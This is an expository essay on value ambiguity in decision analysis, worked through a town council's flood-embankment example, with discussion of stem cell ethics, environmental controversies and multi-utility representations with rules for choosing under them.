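# Value ambiguity in decision analysis: when unsettled values matter more than uncertain facts

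## Probabilities, utilities and what a decision analysis can leave unsettled

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain and matter in more than one respect. It combines judgements of how likely each outcome is, expressed as probabilities, with judgements of how good each outcome would be, expressed by a utility function that gives each outcome a number. The analyst calculates each option's expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

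Experts may have no good grounds for choosing one set of probabilities over another. There may also be value ambiguity, where the people whose goals the analysis serves cannot settle on a single utility function. This can happen because one person cannot weigh the goals exactly or because several people weigh them differently.

### A worked example

Suppose a town council has to decide before winter whether to raise a river embankment. The work costs £2 million and will certainly keep the water out. Without it, a flood would ruin 40 homes. The council's engineers put the probability of a flood at 0.3.

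| | Flood (0.3) | No flood (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the embankment | £2 million spent, no homes flooded | £2 million spent, no homes flooded |
| Do nothing | Nothing spent, 40 homes flooded | Nothing spent, no homes flooded |

The layout, with options in the rows, states of the world in the columns and consequences in the cells, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) takes his theory as the standard account. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × U(outcome of the option in s). Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among actions meet certain conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities. One of the conditions is completeness, which requires that, for any two actions, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Value ambiguity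 puts that condition in doubt, because a person who cannot weigh the goals may be unable to rank some pairs of actions.

The council still needs its utilities. It judges outcomes by two attributes, money spent and homes flooded, and the usual way to combine attributes is to add them up:

U = k1·U1 + ... + kn·Un

U1, U2 and so on are the outcome's scores on each attribute, here from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The k's are weights that sum to 1. If the council gives homes a weight of 0.8 and money 0.2, raising the embankment has a utility of 0.80 whether or not the flood comes. Doing nothing has a utility of 1 without a flood and 0.2 with one, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The council should therefore raise the embankment, though the difference in expected utility is only 0.04.

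### What a weight means

The 0.8 means that the council judges going from 40 flooded homes to none to be worth four times as much as going from £2 million spent to nothing spent. Saying only that homes are four times as important as money is wrong, or at least incomplete, because it leaves out the sizes of these two changes. This puts the value of the change in homes at £8 million, or £200,000 a home if every home and every pound counts alike. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a rate a value trade-off, meaning how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another.

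A weight has meaning only in relation to the range of its attribute, so the weights have to change if a cheaper contractor offers to do the work for £500,000. The council still values each home at £200,000, so the 40 homes are worth sixteen times the new cost, and the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. The expected utilities become 0.94 for building and 0.72 for doing nothing. If the council kept its old weights because its principles had not changed, it would get 0.80 and 0.76 again, as if saving £1.5 million made no difference.

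People do make this mistake. Weights should grow with the range of outcomes, but in two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, they did not respond to the range when people stated the importance of each attribute directly. Most practitioners now prefer swing weighting, in which people judge how much it matters to move each attribute from a worse to a better level. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, illustrates it with a family choosing a toaster. Fred cares most about even toasting, but evenness gets only 15 points out of 100, against 30 for price, because every shortlisted toaster toasts better than average while the prices differ by £12. Similarly, safety can deserve less weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe.

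Adding up scores also assumes that the score for one attribute does not depend on the level of another. This assumption fails for a diner whose preference among wines depends on the main dish. The additive form is more restrictive still once probabilities are involved, as two gambles at even odds show. In the first, the council either spends nothing and loses no homes, or spends £2 million and loses all 40. In the second, it either spends £2 million and loses no homes, or spends nothing and loses all 40. Both gambles have an expected utility of 0.5 under the additive form. A councillor who dreads paying and being flooded anyway would prefer the second, and no choice of weights can represent that preference. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, a study of how to eradicate an invasive crayfish in Sweden, Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) concede that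 the additive form restricts preferences substantially. They accept it because only the weights remain to be found, and because the alternatives need many more numbers.

### Two gaps

Ongaro (2022), in *Uncertainty for uncertain decision makers*, lists five elements of a decision problem: the available actions, the possible states, the consequences, the probabilities and the utilities. A decision-maker can be in doubt about any of them. Severe uncertainty is doubt about the probabilities, and value ambiguity is doubt about the utilities.

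Severe uncertainty is the lack of a single well-supported probability distribution, which is different from merely not knowing what will happen. Bradley and Drechsler compare someone about to toss a coin of unknown bias with someone who has tossed it 1,000 times and found it fair. Neither knows how the next toss will land, but only the second has good grounds for a probability of one half. The council's engineers might be more like the first person, with a short run of river readings and a belief that the chance of a flood is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Over that range, the expected utility of doing nothing falls from 0.84 to 0.68, while the expected utility of building is 0.80. An analyst can always pick one figure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of decisions "under risk" that treating the probabilities as known is then a chosen simplification, often a useful one.

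Value ambiguity can leave the council just as unable to choose, even when its probabilities are settled. If the chance of a flood is fixed at 0.3 and the weight on homes can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the better option depends on the weight. At 0.7, building scores 0.70 and doing nothing 0.79, while at 0.9, building scores 0.90 and doing nothing 0.73. In *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues call this condition value uncertainty, which they define as an inability to decide, at a given time, how one's values rank or how far apart they are. The council can rank its values, since it puts 40 homes above £2 million throughout the range, but it can't decide how far apart they are. If the council were sure of its weights today but likely to hold different ones next year, Hermerén and colleagues would call this value instability.

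People's values are often unsettled because an option is unfamiliar. In one of Bradley and Drechsler's examples, it is hard to rank fermented Baltic herring against a cup of coffee if one has hardly ever eaten the herring. But knowing the facts does not always help. They also imagine a buyer who knows every specification of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari and still cannot say whether speed matters more than safety or comfort.

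The analyst could put probabilities on the weight itself. If 0.7 and 0.9 seem equally plausible, she can use their average, 0.8, and calculate as before. But it is hard to say what these probabilities would be about. Perhaps they are about what the buyer really prefers, which a few test drives would reveal. That is plausible for cars, but less so for someone torn between helping a friend and furthering her own interests, who wants to know what she should prefer, or for someone choosing between the violin and fencing, whose tastes will form around whichever she takes up. Philosophers who believe in objective facts about value can say that the probabilities are about those facts. Bradley and Drechsler conclude that one can often convert doubt about values into doubt about facts, at least in part, but only by making the doubt about facts more severe.

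### Four types of situation

Putting the two gaps together gives four types of situation. The classification comes from Sahlin, Persson and Vareman (2011), in *Unruhe und Ungewissheit*, a chapter on the risks of stem cell research. (Its first author is the philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin, not Ullrika Sahlin of the crayfish study, which adopts the same scheme.)

| Type | Probabilities | Values | The council's position |
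|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settled | Settled | Flood 0.3, weight on homes 0.8: build |
| 2 | Unsettled | Settled | Flood 0.2 to 0.4, weight 0.8: no clear answer |
| 3 | Settled | Unsettled | Flood 0.3, weight 0.7 to 0.9: no clear answer |
| 4 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Both ranges at once: no clear answer |

Standard decision analysis handles Type 1. For the other types, an analyst can replace the single probability distribution, the single utility function or both with a set, and look for options that do well or badly across that set. The crayfish study describes Type 4 as fairly common. Its example is felling every tree near the sighting of a pest that might live in them. The managers want to protect trees, but felling them is the way to stop the pest, and they are not sure the pest would do harm.

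### One mind, several minds, and moral theory

The range from 0.7 to 0.9 could come from a single leader who has thought hard and cannot narrow it down, or from two councillors, one certain of 0.7 and the other certain of 0.9. Johansen and Rausand, in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*, treat ambiguity within a person and between people as conceptually the same for a decision-maker who acts for herself and for others with a stake. That seems right for the arithmetic, since the range is the same, but it is less convincing as advice. More reflection may help the leader, whereas the two councillors need a bargain or a vote, and averaging their weights to 0.8 gives a weight that neither accepts.

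The councillors may not need a bargain either. Where a group cannot agree on weights, *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends carrying two or more sets of weights through the analysis, because people sometimes still agree on the option. Both councillors would build if the chance of a flood were 0.5, and both would do nothing if it were 0.1. Their disagreement affects the choice only when the probability is between about 0.11 and 0.43.

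Moral uncertainty is doubt about which ethical theory to apply. A councillor may wonder, for example, whether the right course is to minimise total harm or whether the town owes its residents protection whatever the cost. Hermerén and colleagues distinguish this from doubt about values. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism can still be unable to weigh homes against money, though a person unsure of her moral theory will usually be unsure of some weights too.

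A council that simply does not know how its residents feel about floods and taxes has a factual gap, which a survey might fill.

### The word "ambiguity"

In economics, "ambiguity" usually means unknown probabilities. In the standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the urn they know, whether the winning colour is black or white. No single probability for the unknown urn fits both preferences, because black and white would each need a probability below one half. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, surveys the theories that grew out of this puzzle and, for simplicity, assumes a fixed utility function throughout. Ambiguity in that survey is therefore a matter of Type 2 situations, with the values taken as settled.

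Johansen and Rausand have collected several other ways that risk researchers use the word "ambiguity". It can mean that a statement has two readings. The International Risk Governance Council distinguishes interpretative ambiguity, where people read the same results differently, from normative ambiguity, where they disagree about whether a risk is tolerable. The organisation theorist James March used "ambiguities of preference" to mean preferences that are vague, inconsistent or unstable. Johansen and Rausand propose a much broader definition, which covers any case where risk information can be interpreted in more than one way. Value ambiguity is closest to March's usage when it concerns one person, and to normative ambiguity when it concerns several.

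### What it would mean for one gap to matter more

Near the end of the crayfish study, Sahlin and colleagues remark that value ambiguity may be a larger concern in risk management than uncertainty. They give no argument for this, and it is not obvious what "larger" should mean.

One test is whether closing a gap could change the choice. Both of the council's gaps meet this test, because either range is wide enough to change the decision. With more than two options, one could count how many might still be best under each gap.

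Another test is regret, the utility lost by choosing an option other than the best. Utilities under different weights have no common unit, but here money can serve as one. With the weight on homes at 0.8, a council that does nothing gives up an expected £1.2 million if the chance of a flood is really 0.4. With the chance of a flood at 0.3, it gives up £3.4 million if the right weight is 0.9. The uncertain weight therefore produces more regret in this example, but that result depends on the ranges, which are invented. Any real comparison will also depend on who sets the ranges and how. The weight's range, 0.7 to 0.9, is as wide as the probability's, 0.2 to 0.4, but it puts the worth of a flooded home anywhere from about £117,000 to £450,000, nearly a fourfold spread, while the probability only doubles.

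Even with the probability settled at 0.3 and the weight at 0.8, the council does not know whether this winter will bring a flood. If it could find out in advance, it would build only when a flood was coming and save £2 million seven times in ten, an average gain of £1.4 million. Analysts call this gain the expected value of perfect information. It measures ignorance of the world in general, and severe uncertainty is only part of that ignorance. It has no exact counterpart for values unless someone is willing to put probabilities on the weights. Ignorance of the world and value ambiguity are also not always separate, since according to the crayfish study, value ambiguity can be stronger when the outcomes are highly uncertain.

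## Stem cell research: arguments that values can be the larger problem

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, so doctors hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. Researchers usually obtain them by destroying an embryo a few days old. The New Atlantis (2012) identifies three moral issues in the debate: the status of the embryo, the treatments that might result, and the gain in scientific knowledge. It calls the embryo's status the most contested.

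People can agree on the facts and still disagree about an embryo's moral status. More than half of all fertilised eggs die naturally. Some people conclude from this that using a few embryos in research should not trouble anyone. Others can accept the figure and reply that an embryo's life still has value to the embryo itself. EuroStemCell's guide *Embryonic stem cell research* presents both views. In the preface to their edited volume on stem cell ethics, Hug and Hermerén recall that the debate soon came down to three or four basic positions, whose arguments people repeated for years.

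The four types of situation come from a chapter on stem cell risks that Nils-Eric Sahlin and colleagues wrote for the same volume. They concentrate on long-term effects. Nobody knows what these will be or when they will appear, and people cannot easily put a value on consequences they have never experienced. The stem cell case therefore includes people who are sure of their values but disagree with each other, and people who are unsure of their own values.

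### Uncertain values and unstable values

Hermerén and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is certain what an antibiotic will do but is still torn between helping the patient now and slowing the spread of resistant bacteria.

Their hardest case is a three-year-old whose neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, has returned after a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. These cells do not come from embryos, so the embryo's status is not at issue. Another transplant might work, but it could cause considerable suffering. With each relapse the odds become harder to estimate. The parents and doctors also become less sure how to weigh a chance of survival against the child's pain, which is value uncertainty. The parents may also change their minds about the right decision from one day to the next without learning anything new. This value instability is a particular problem for regulators, whose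 rules are supposed to last.

Hermerén and colleagues group the causes into three kinds. The first is framing, in which a situation or a choice of words makes some values more prominent. Hardly anyone opposes the slogan "Yes to Life" until they consider what it could mean for women's health, or for children born very early with severe disabilities. The second is ambivalence, as when the same test result seems to be a reason both for hope and for stopping. The third is lack of self-knowledge. The parents may not understand their own motives, and the doctors may not know what the parents want.

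The remedy for uncertainty about values depends on its cause. If people are unsure because the outcomes are unfamiliar, Hermerén and colleagues recommend more research. If suffering far away does not seem quite real to them, they may need to go and see it. But if their values are inconsistent, they will have to decide which ones matter more.

### Research can settle facts without settling values

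One could defend the crayfish study's remark about value ambiguity by arguing that research narrows the range of plausible probabilities but not the range of acceptable weights. Values would then account for a larger share of the remaining difficulty as research continues.

Values seem to be the larger problem in tobacco policy too. *Facing residual uncertainty* (2020), an article from SBU, Sweden's agency for health technology assessment, says that the evidence on the effects and costs of measures against smoking can be clear while governments hold completely different opinions about policy. The town council deciding on its embankment could be in the same position. Suppose more river readings narrow the estimated chance of a flood from 0.2–0.4 to 0.28–0.32. A weight of 0.7 on homes would still favour doing nothing, and a weight of 0.9 would still favour building.

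However, research does not always narrow the range of probabilities. If a harm takes decades to appear, a trial that starts today cannot detect it until then. SBU, drawing on a report by European science advisers, calls it wishful thinking to expect more and better research to remove all uncertainty. Systems whose parts interact strongly are especially hard to predict.

Research can also change the weights people give to outcomes. People who learn what life is like after a treatment may find out how much they mind its side effects. In the neuroblastoma case, the parents' values become less certain as the odds become harder to estimate, so better estimates might steady those values. But new experiences can also make values less stable, as Hermerén and colleagues note.

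Research can also settle a choice without changing anyone's weights, as it would for the two councillors if the readings put the chance of a flood at 0.5. It may do the same for the dispute over stem cells. Researchers can now reprogram ordinary body cells to behave much like embryonic ones, without using an embryo. If these induced cells were just as safe and effective, someone who regards an embryo as a person and someone who regards it as a clump of cells could both accept them. Whether they are as good is a factual question, and scientists disagreed about it while some politicians were already embracing induced cells as a replacement, according to *Do we Still Need Human Embryonic Stem Cells for Stem Cell-Based Therapies?* (2011).

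The argument that values can be the larger problem is therefore strongest for old disputes over familiar outcomes, where no new option is likely and the evidence has settled but still leaves the choice dependent on how people weigh those outcomes. Tobacco policy may fit this description, but stem cell research did not, at least while induced pluripotent stem cells were new.

### Weights affect every outcome

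Another argument is that the weights affect the score of every outcome, whereas an uncertain fact often affects only some of the options. For the council, changing the chance of a flood alters only the score for doing nothing, while changing the weight on homes alters the scores of both options.

But a choice depends on the difference between the options' scores. With additive utilities, the difference between options A and B is

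EU(A) − EU(B) = k1·(A1 − B1) + ... + kn·(An − Bn)

where A1 is A's expected score on the first attribute, B1 is B's, and so on. If two options score the same on an attribute, its weight cannot affect the choice between them. If A scores at least as well as B on every attribute, no set of weights can put B ahead.

Suppose the council has decided to build and has two offers, an earth bank and a concrete wall, at £2 million each. If both would hold, increasing the weight on homes from 0.7 to 0.9 raises both scores from 0.70 to 0.90 and leaves them tied. The choice then depends on whether the earth bank would hold in a flood, because that affects only one option.

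The argument is more convincing when the same weights serve many decisions. A national agency that undervalues homes will make the same mistake on every river, while errors in its separate flood estimates may partly cancel out. But some factual errors also affect every river, such as a wrong estimate of how quickly heavy rain is becoming more common. So the argument gives an agency a reason to check its weights carefully, but it does not show that they are usually the larger problem.

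### Disputes about facts can stand in for disputes about values

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) begins with the 2000 American presidential election. The result depended on who had more votes in Florida, which is a matter of counting. The certified margin was 537 votes, and more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show no vote or more than one. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts and the political process produced a widely accepted president in 36 days. Sarewitz doubts that a team of experts could have done so.

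Sarewitz thinks many environmental disputes are similar. Each side starts with its own values and interests. Nature is complicated enough that each side can find sound facts to support its position, often from different scientific disciplines, so more research gives both sides more to argue with. He observes that people's standards of proof can depend on their goals. Conservatives were the most willing to say that the science justified building a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, while liberals were more willing to say it justified cutting greenhouse gas emissions. He concludes that people must bring the underlying value disputes into the open and settle them politically before science can help much.

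The Florida case shows that a dispute over a number can be a dispute over a rule, since counting could not settle which ballots ought to count. But both sides in Florida accepted the authority of the courts, and many environmental disputes have nothing comparable. Sarewitz also cites broader evidence that research and controversy have often grown together. That could be because research feeds controversy, or because controversy attracts research funding. Disputes that research has ended are also easy to miss, because nobody argues about them any more.

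People can also mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in values. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, gives the example of someone who chooses Rice Krispies over Corn Flakes. Her choice looks like a matter of taste, but she may think she saw a spider in the Corn Flakes. Likewise, a person who opposes a trial of embryonic stem cells may be worried about long-term harm to patients, not about embryos.

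In the council's decision, building is worthwhile if the chance of a flood multiplied by the value of the 40 homes exceeds £2 million. Suppose two councillors both value the homes at £8 million, but one puts the chance of a flood at 0.2 and the other at 0.3. Their expected losses are £1.6 million and £2.4 million, so they vote on opposite sides. Residents who saw only the votes might conclude that one councillor cared less about homes. An analyst who asked each councillor for probabilities and weights separately would find that they disagreed only about the chance of a flood. The managers of Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona also disagreed about facts, and more research can help with such disputes.

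### Facts and values inside a model

Winsberg doubts that anyone can fully separate facts from values in practice. To decide whether the evidence for a claim is good enough, scientists have to consider how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should want stronger evidence before concluding that a drug contains no toxin than before concluding that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

People who build models make many decisions that depend partly on values. According to Winsberg, everyone in the disputes over which models to use during the COVID-19 pandemic agreed that avoiding disease was valuable, but they disagreed about how valuable it was compared with avoiding other harms, such as lost schooling. Whether to include race in a model of vaccine distribution depends partly on how much overall health one would give up to reduce racial disparities. Winsberg argues that scientists cannot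 list the values behind such decisions, because they often cannot tell how much their choices reflect their values rather than their reading of the evidence.

Modellers' values can affect their estimates, which makes it harder to tell whether uncertainty about facts or ambiguity about values is the larger problem. If modellers lean towards high estimates of deaths because underestimating seems worse than overestimating, some of the spread between models that looks like uncertainty about facts comes from their values. A minister who then gives deaths an especially high weight, also out of caution, may count the same concern twice. But this overlap doesn't show that value ambiguity is the larger problem.

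It is also a problem for Sarewitz's advice to settle values before turning to science. Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, object that he still relies on the traditional division between producing facts and arguing over values. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, is less willing to give up that division and argues that scientists should minimise the influence of non-scientific values when they accept or reject claims, even if they cannot exclude it. The more they succeed, the more sense it makes to compare the two gaps.

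Winsberg also denies that one person's values can really be in conflict. He thinks a suitable choice problem will always reveal what they are. But if the parents in the neuroblastoma case were forced to choose today, they could choose differently tomorrow with no new information, so today's choice would not show that they had a settled weight. Winsberg's view still allows for value ambiguity between people, since he accepts that their values differ.

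### Putting probabilities on rival valuations

An analyst who is willing to put probabilities on a weight can also put them on whole rival valuations. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, set out the most popular version of this approach, though they do not defend it. A person lists the valuations she thinks might be correct, where a valuation is a rule that gives each option a number. She gives each valuation v a probability p(v), and then scores each option x by its average value:

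W(x) = the sum, over all valuations v, of p(v) × v(x)

Oddie (1994), an early contributor to this approach, applied his framework to experiments on embryos. He wanted to show that people can justify a decision about such experiments without first settling the embryo's moral status.

Suppose funding a research programme is worth 10 if embryos have no special status and −50 if they are persons, and not funding it is worth 0. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.1 to embryos being persons calculates an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so she funds the programme. But it is hard to say why the bad case should be −50. If it were −100, the expected value would be −1 and she would refuse. Calculating an expected value requires a common scale for views that may have little in common. Dietrich and Jabarian call the assumption that values are measurable and comparable in this way "strong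 and debatable".

They add that comparisons are easier to justify when the valuations are of a similar type, but the difficulty can remain when only one weight is in doubt. Suppose the council thinks that weights of 0.7 and 0.9 on homes are equally probable, and that the chance of a flood is 0.2. The average weight is 0.8, which favours doing nothing, by 0.84 to 0.80. Yet the same two weights value the 40 homes at about £4.7 million and £18 million, an average of £11.3 million. A 0.2 chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about £2.3 million, which favours building. The advice depends on whether a point of utility or a pound is assumed to be worth the same under both valuations.

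The order of averaging can also matter. An analyst can score a risky option under each valuation and then average those scores, or first average the valuations' scores for each outcome and then use those averages to score the option. The two methods agree if every valuation scores a risky option by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, but they can disagree if some valuation gives extra weight to avoiding risk.

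A more cautious rule, maximin, scores each option by its lowest value under any valuation with a probability above zero. It would reject the research programme even if the chance that embryos are persons were one in a million. It still needs a common scale to compare values across valuations. Żuradzki (2014), in *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation*, interprets the pro-life view of early embryos as a similarly cautious response to doubt about what embryos are.

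With a utility set, an analyst doesn't need probabilities for the valuations or a common scale, as long as the options are compared under one utility function at a time. If the chance of a flood is 0.2, the council would learn that doing nothing is better for weights below about 0.83 and building is better for weights above that. The council would not have to pretend to be certain. Hermerén and colleagues warn that pretending to be certain can lead to serious mistakes in hard cases, such as the treatment of very premature babies.

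The council would also get no single recommendation. A set does not record which weights seem more plausible, so a weight the council finds barely credible can keep an option from being ruled out as well as one it finds convincing. Someone has to decide which utility functions to include in the set, and if they include too many, the analysis may not rule out any options.

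## How a set of utility functions is written down and used to choose

Expected utility theory normally assumes completeness, which value ambiguity puts in doubt. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out what remains of the theory without that assumption. He thought all the axioms described behaviour inaccurately, but he doubted only completeness as a standard for how people ought to choose.

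Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the council is sure of the 0.3 chance of a flood but not of its weight on homes. If it were indifferent between building and doing nothing, a £10,000 discount from the contractor would make building better. But even with the discount, doing nothing is better at a weight of 0.7 and building is better at 0.9, so the two remain unranked.

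Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects the preferences a person does have. If she prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), but u(x) > u(y) does not imply that she prefers x to y. For the council, a weight of 0.8 gives such a function, which puts building ahead although the council has no such preference. Someone who knew only the 0.8 could not tell which rankings were the council's own and which came from the choice of number. In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann withdrew one of the original theorems and restored it under stronger conditions.

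### The representation theorem

The alternative is to keep every utility function that fits the person's preferences. If U is the set of these functions, then

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

If some functions in U put x ahead and others put y ahead, the person does not rank them. She is indifferent only if every function gives them equal utility. When the options are uncertain, u(x) stands for expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out axioms for expected utility in the 1940s, mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" for people who cannot always compare options, but they did not develop it.

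Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved when such a set exists. They consider preferences over lotteries, which are options with stated probabilities. The possible outcomes must form what mathematicians call a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies, and so does every sum of money between two limits. The preferences must meet three conditions:

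1. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
2. If p is at least as good as q, then a mixture of p and r is at least as good as the same mixture of q and r (independence).
3. If p is at least as good as q all along a sequence of pairs that approaches a limit, then the same holds at the limit (continuity).

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if some closed, convex set of continuous utility functions represents them. ("Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" that it contains its limits.)

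The most important condition is independence. If the council prefers one flood plan to another, it should still prefer the first when either plan has an even chance of being replaced by the same government scheme. Independence would be unreasonable for physical mixtures. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's tastes for coffee, milk and sugar obey it. It is more plausible for lotteries, because only one of the outcomes will happen.

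*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) explains geometrically why a set of utility functions appears. Each lottery can be written as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. Subtracting one list from another gives a direction, which records how much probability moves from some outcomes to others. Because of independence, whether a person accepts a change depends only on its direction. The sum of two acceptable directions is also acceptable, so the acceptable directions form a cone. A utility function belongs to U if it gives no acceptable direction a negative value. Any direction outside the cone can be separated from it by a plane, which corresponds to a utility function in U that gives that direction a negative value. A person therefore accepts a change exactly when no function in U gives it a negative value.

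Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of its rankings. Adding to the set a weighted average of two of its functions doesn't change the preferences either, because if both functions rank x at least as high as y, so does their average. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after each is expanded to include everything that these operations and their limits can produce. So if one councillor is certain the weight is 0.7 and another is certain it is 0.9, they agree on exactly the comparisons that a leader open to every weight from 0.7 to 0.9 can settle.

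Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that under a weaker form of continuity, a version of the theorem holds for any countable set of outcomes but fails for uncountable ones. This limit doesn't affect most practical analyses, which deal with only a few outcomes.

### Writing the set down

The simplest way to describe a utility set is to give each weight an interval, such as 0.7 to 0.9 for homes. With three or more attributes, the intervals interact because the weights have to sum to 1.

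A more flexible way is to use linear constraints. With additive utilities, every comparison a person makes between two outcomes becomes an inequality in the weights. If she thinks outcome r is at least as good as outcome s, then

k1·(U1(r) − U1(s)) + ... + kn·(Un(r) − Un(s)) ≥ 0

*Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences* (Troffaes and Sahlin, 2017) derives its constraints from comparisons between outcomes and lotteries. A person who can only rank the attributes also supplies constraints, such as k1 ≥ k2 ≥ k3.

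A finite number of these constraints encloses a polytope, a region with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Ranking three attributes gives a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Suppose option A scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 on the three attributes, and B scores 0.5 on each. A's lead over B is 0.10 at the first corner, 0.15 at the second and about 0.03 at the third. The lead is a linear function of the weights, so its minimum over the triangle is at a corner. A is therefore better for everyone who accepts the ranking, even though B does better on the third attribute. In *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen review methods that work from incomplete information of this kind and let the analyst collect more as the analysis proceeds.

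At the other extreme, the set can contain every increasing function of an attribute, which assumes only that more is better. For money, one lottery beats another under all these functions if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that amount, and for some amounts a better chance. An even chance of £100 or £40 beats an even chance of £100 or £20. But the set doesn't rank £50 for certain against an even chance of £100 or nothing. Narrower sets, such as all the increasing functions consistent with disliking risk, can rank more pairs.

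### When the probabilities are also a set

If experts also disagree about probabilities, the analyst can keep a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions and allow every combination, or she can keep a single set of pairs, in which each utility function comes with its own probabilities. Nau finds no compelling axioms behind the first approach but thinks it arises naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities separately, as they often do. The second approach suits a group whose members each have their own beliefs and values.

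A set of pairs need not be convex. For example, suppose one new councillor puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 and the weight on homes at 0.9, while another puts them at 0.42 and 0.7.

| | Chance of flood | Weight on homes | Build | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Second councillor | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| Average of the two | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.792 |

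Both councillors would prefer to do nothing, but someone with the average of their probabilities and the average of their weights would build.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, consider the general case of two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. The only probability/utility pairs that respect all the strict preferences the two people share are their own two. Even a compromise very close to one person's pair violates some shared preference. The set of pairs therefore consists of two isolated points, and the usual proofs, which rely on convexity, do not apply to it.

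Allowing every combination has a different drawback. It would include the second councillor's probability of 0.42 with the first councillor's weight of 0.9, a combination that strongly favours building, by 0.90 to about 0.62, but that neither councillor holds. The choice would then appear open even though the two councillors agree. But separate sets make calculation easier, since the highest and lowest expected utilities always occur at corners of the two sets. They also let an analyst vary the weights while holding the probabilities fixed, which she has to do to find out which gap matters more.

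### Rules for choosing

The most cautious way to reject options is interval dominance, which rejects an option if its highest possible expected utility is below another option's lowest. It can fail to reject an option that is worse under every utility function in the set. For example, suppose one option is a prize for certain and the other is a 90% chance of the same prize, whose utility x is known only to be between 0.5 and 1. The certain prize has an expected utility between 0.5 and 1, and the gamble has one between 0.45 and 0.9. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance rejects neither option, even though the certain prize is better whatever x is, because x is always more than 0.9x.

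Pairwise dominance does reject the gamble, because it compares the two options under one utility function at a time. But it can keep an option that is never best. Suppose three options are worth x, 1 − x and 0.4, with x anywhere between 0 and 1. The larger of x and 1 − x is always at least 0.5, so the third option is never best. Pairwise dominance still keeps it, because the first option is worse when x is below 0.4 and the second is worse when x is above 0.6. A stricter rule keeps only options that are best under at least one combination of utility function and probabilities, so it rejects the third.

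Two other rules usually pick a single option. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald considered this rule in 1950, according to *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*. The other rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Both choose the third option, which has a worst case of 0.4 and a maximum regret of 0.6. Each of the other options has a worst case of 0 and a maximum regret of 1.

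In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares most of these rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The same numbers describe value ambiguity if heads and tails are read as two attributes and the chance of heads as the weight on the first.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
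| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | 1.95 |

Interval dominance rejects only option 4, which always scores below 2.35, the minimum for option 5. Pairwise dominance also rejects option 6, because option 1 beats it throughout the range. Keeping only the options that are best somewhere in the range leaves 1, 2 and 3. Option 5 is never best, but it has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret.

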